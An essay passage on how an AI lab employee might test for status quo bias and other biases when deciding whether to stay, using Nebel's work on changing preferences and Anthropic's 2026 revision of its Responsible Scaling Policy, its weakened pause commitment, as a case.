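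Dismissing her answer because she is an insider would be just as wrong. She may have watched a manager delay a release over a worrying test result, which an outsider could not have known about. An outsider who says no may be uninformed, and he too has absorbed his friends' opinions.

To separate the two, she could list the important beliefs she has changed since joining and what changed her mind about each. One belief to check is that a competitor would move faster if her lab stopped. She might hold it because she has seen how quickly rivals matched her lab's last three models, or because she has heard it at lunch for five years. In the second case, she should look for evidence before relying on the belief.

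A former colleague who saw the same evidence and now works elsewhere can help, although people who leave have often already lost confidence in the lab. The employee will probably learn more by asking him what he saw than by asking whether she should resign.

She also shouldn't assume that time at a lab always makes people complacent. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned about extinction. Perhaps they learned something alarming, or the early recruits were more worried to begin with. To find out, someone would have to record what new employees believe and ask them again years later.

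Jobs also change what people want. Nebel discusses this in response to the philosopher Dale Dorsey, using the case of Erin, the failed dancer who became a painter. Erin trained herself to prefer painting so that she would stop feeling frustrated. Dorsey argued that her new preference doesn't make painting the better life for her, since which life is better should not depend on which one is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this principle is too strong because it would even rule out counting transition costs, which depend on where a person already is.

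He adds that a person's present attitudes can rightly affect what is good for her. To be a great basketball player, he would have needed more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy. He sees no reason to judge his life from that very different man's point of view. An employee who has come to love her research can likewise count that love when she asks what would be best for her, even though she wouldn't feel it if she had gone elsewhere.

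A lab employee can't count her enjoyment of the work in the same way when she asks what would be best for the world as when she asks what would be best for her. Nebel distinguishes a preference that is good to have from a preference for something good. The employee may be lucky to enjoy training models, but her enjoyment doesn't make the models any safer.

### Which company is the status quo?

The lab may have changed while the employee stayed the same. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and its employees could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the company they had joined.

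Someone who joined Anthropic in June 2025 could have read its public promise, in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the company could not yet protect a powerful model well enough against theft, it would pause training on any model of similar or greater ability. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

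The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, the company separated its own plans from the stricter measures it thought the whole industry should take, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level could make such a case and its own safeguards were weaker than theirs.

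Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

It isn't obvious how much changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that the footnote had always made the old commitment conditional, and that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. But it had reversed the default. Under the old policy, it started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors lagged behind. Now it starts from looser requirements and tightens them if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the update fairly favourably, partly because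 they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because it would now publish regular risk reports on its models.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. That would not reassure an employee who had joined because the company had promised to pause.

Staying keeps her employer and team the same, but if the status quo she has in mind is working for a company with that promise, neither staying nor leaving preserves it. She can't defend staying as the cautious choice that keeps things as they were, because the promise she valued is already gone. Colleagues who joined at other times will compare the new policy with different earlier versions. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the company broadened that exception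 in the second version.

When the status quo is ambiguous, Nebel suggests asking which description matters for the comparison, or else treating the status quo as whatever the person regards it to be. The employee could find out what she regards as the status quo by imagining two job offers, one with her present colleagues under the new policy and the other with equally able strangers under the old one. If she would choose her colleagues, she is attached mainly to them, and the change of policy has not taken away what she wanted to keep. If she would choose the strangers, she has a reason to look for another employer whose promises she trusts more.

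She can also test her opinion of the policy. Suppose she defended the old commitment in January and its removal in March. If she would also welcome its return tomorrow, she may simply approve of whatever the policy is. If Anthropic's reasons persuaded her, she should be able to say what she learned between January and March, since the worry about less careful competitors was already in the footnote she had read when she joined.

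### Duties not to take part

All these comparisons assume that she is free to choose whichever job has the better results. Bostrom and Ord set aside both duties and the view that an outcome is worse if someone did wrong to bring it about.

Suppose a researcher calculates that the lab job is better than the non-profit by 30 points, counting everyone affected. She would join and she would stay, so her answers are consistent. But if she has a duty not to help expose people to a danger they haven't accepted, it may be wrong for her to do either. She might notice this if she still feels, after the calculation, that working there would be wrong. She shouldn't dismiss that feeling just because the test showed no bias.

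The feeling isn't proof of a duty, either. If it were always wrong to expose others to a small risk of death without asking them, driving to work would be wrong. Most people accept driving because pedestrians also benefit from roads and because drivers follow rules set by a public authority. Someone who defends building advanced AI could argue that everyone stands to gain from it too. It would be harder to argue that a public authority has set the rules. Coxon made a similar complaint, that private companies were deciding by themselves.

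How directly she is involved in the work also matters. Someone who trains a dangerous model is more responsible for it than someone who cooks lunch at the lab, though both help the lab operate. If her duty is only to avoid certain work, she might satisfy it by changing teams.

Nebel describes a way to include duties in the comparison. In his example, two strangers are drowning, and he could save them by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. If only the number of deaths mattered, he should take it. But he suggests that the world where he leaves it with her may be better overall, because he acts rightly in it. The researcher could similarly subtract points from her 30 for acting wrongly. The lab job is still better if she subtracts 10 and worse if she subtracts 50, but she can't work out from the calculation which number to use. Someone who thinks the duty is absolute will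 refuse to put a number on it.

She would do better to consider the duty first. She can ask whether anyone with her knowledge may do this work, rule out whatever she thinks is forbidden, and use the test only to compare the remaining options. Swapping the starting point is still a useful check on her honesty. If she would think it wrong to accept the job as an outsider but sees nothing wrong in doing it now, she needs to explain the difference. An outsider who refuses on principle should likewise ask whether he would recognise the same duty if he already had the job.

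### Biases that survive the swap

Some people would overvalue lab work whether or not they already had a job at a lab. They may find the technical problems fascinating, enjoy the prestige, or share the enthusiasm for new technology that Hofmann called progress bias. Because they would both join and stay for these reasons, the test would not reveal the mistake.

As before, let D be the true value of the lab job minus that of the alternative. Let e be the amount by which she overvalues the lab wherever she is, and b the extra amount she adds when she already works there. If switching were free, she would judge the lab better by D + e from outside and by D + e + b from inside. The difference between the two judgments is b, her status quo bias, because e cancels out however large it is.

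Suppose D is −30, e is 60 and b is zero. She judges the lab job better by 30 points whether or not she already works there, so she would join despite losing 20 points by moving, and would never think of leaving. Once there, she ought to leave, since the lab job is actually worse by 30 points and she would lose only 15 by leaving. A negative e is equally possible. Someone whose friends all despise the labs may refuse every offer from one and be sure that he would resign if he worked there, even though he could do a lot of good.

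To detect e, she has to change something other than her starting point. If she suspects that the pay and the prestige are biasing her, she can imagine that the same lab paid half as much and that nobody outside it had heard of it. She may reasonably want the job less. But if she also becomes less confident that her work makes the world safer, the money or the prestige was probably affecting that belief, because neither is evidence for it.

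She can also imagine a researcher at a lab she considers reckless who gives her reasons for staying: the work is important, a replacement would be worse, and rivals will go ahead anyway. If she would not accept these reasons from him, she must name a fact that makes them better in her case. "We are more careful" is such a fact if she can point to a release that her lab delayed and the other lab would not have delayed.

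Predictions are a slower but more objective check. She could write down ten separate things she expects her lab to do over the next year, such as finishing a safety project on time or publishing a bad test result. If she were equally likely to err in either direction, there would be only about a 5.5 percent chance that eight or more would turn out worse than she predicted.

Anthropic committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to sharing the unredacted version with its regular-clearance staff. This gives those employees an unusual way to check their judgment, because they can write down what they expect a report to contain before they open it. But as Williams and Freund point out, the company largely reports on itself. If everyone there is too optimistic in the same way, an employee's prediction and the report could agree and both be wrong.

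### Asking only the people who stay

A university researcher who has never looked at a lab's vacancies may have drifted as much as a lab employee who has never thought about leaving. Nobody asks the researcher to justify his choice, because it isn't visible. Someone who thinks the labs are dangerous may be tempted to put the join-today question only to their employees, who are easier to challenge because they have a job to defend.

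Suppose there are 1,000 AI safety researchers, half at labs and half elsewhere, and that 50 in each group are in the wrong place only because of status quo bias. If everyone takes the test and it works perfectly, 50 people leave the labs and 50 join. The labs have as many safety researchers as before, and 100 people are better placed. If only the lab researchers take it, 50 leave and nobody joins. The labs lose a tenth of their safety researchers, and the 50 outsiders who should have replaced them stay where they are.

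One-sided testing also distorts the argument about whether people should work at labs. A critic could truthfully report that one lab researcher in ten stays because of bias. Readers would probably take this as evidence against working at a lab, even if a survey would have found that the same proportion of outsiders stay in their jobs because of bias. A lab's recruiter could mislead people in the opposite direction by asking only academics whether habit was keeping them at their universities.

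The test can mislead an employee who applies it only after bad weeks. Suppose that on average she thinks the lab job is 5 points better than the alternative, but her opinion swings 10 points either way depending on her week. After a bad week, she may conclude that the job is 5 points worse. She would do better to choose in advance when to apply the test, or to apply it after good weeks as well.

Some unequal treatment may be justified. If one person wrongly joining a dangerous project does more harm than one person wrongly staying away, critics have a reason to examine employees first, but they should argue openly that the harms differ in this way. That claim is more plausible for people who train models than for people who test them, since a good tester who never applies might have caught a fault that everyone else missed.
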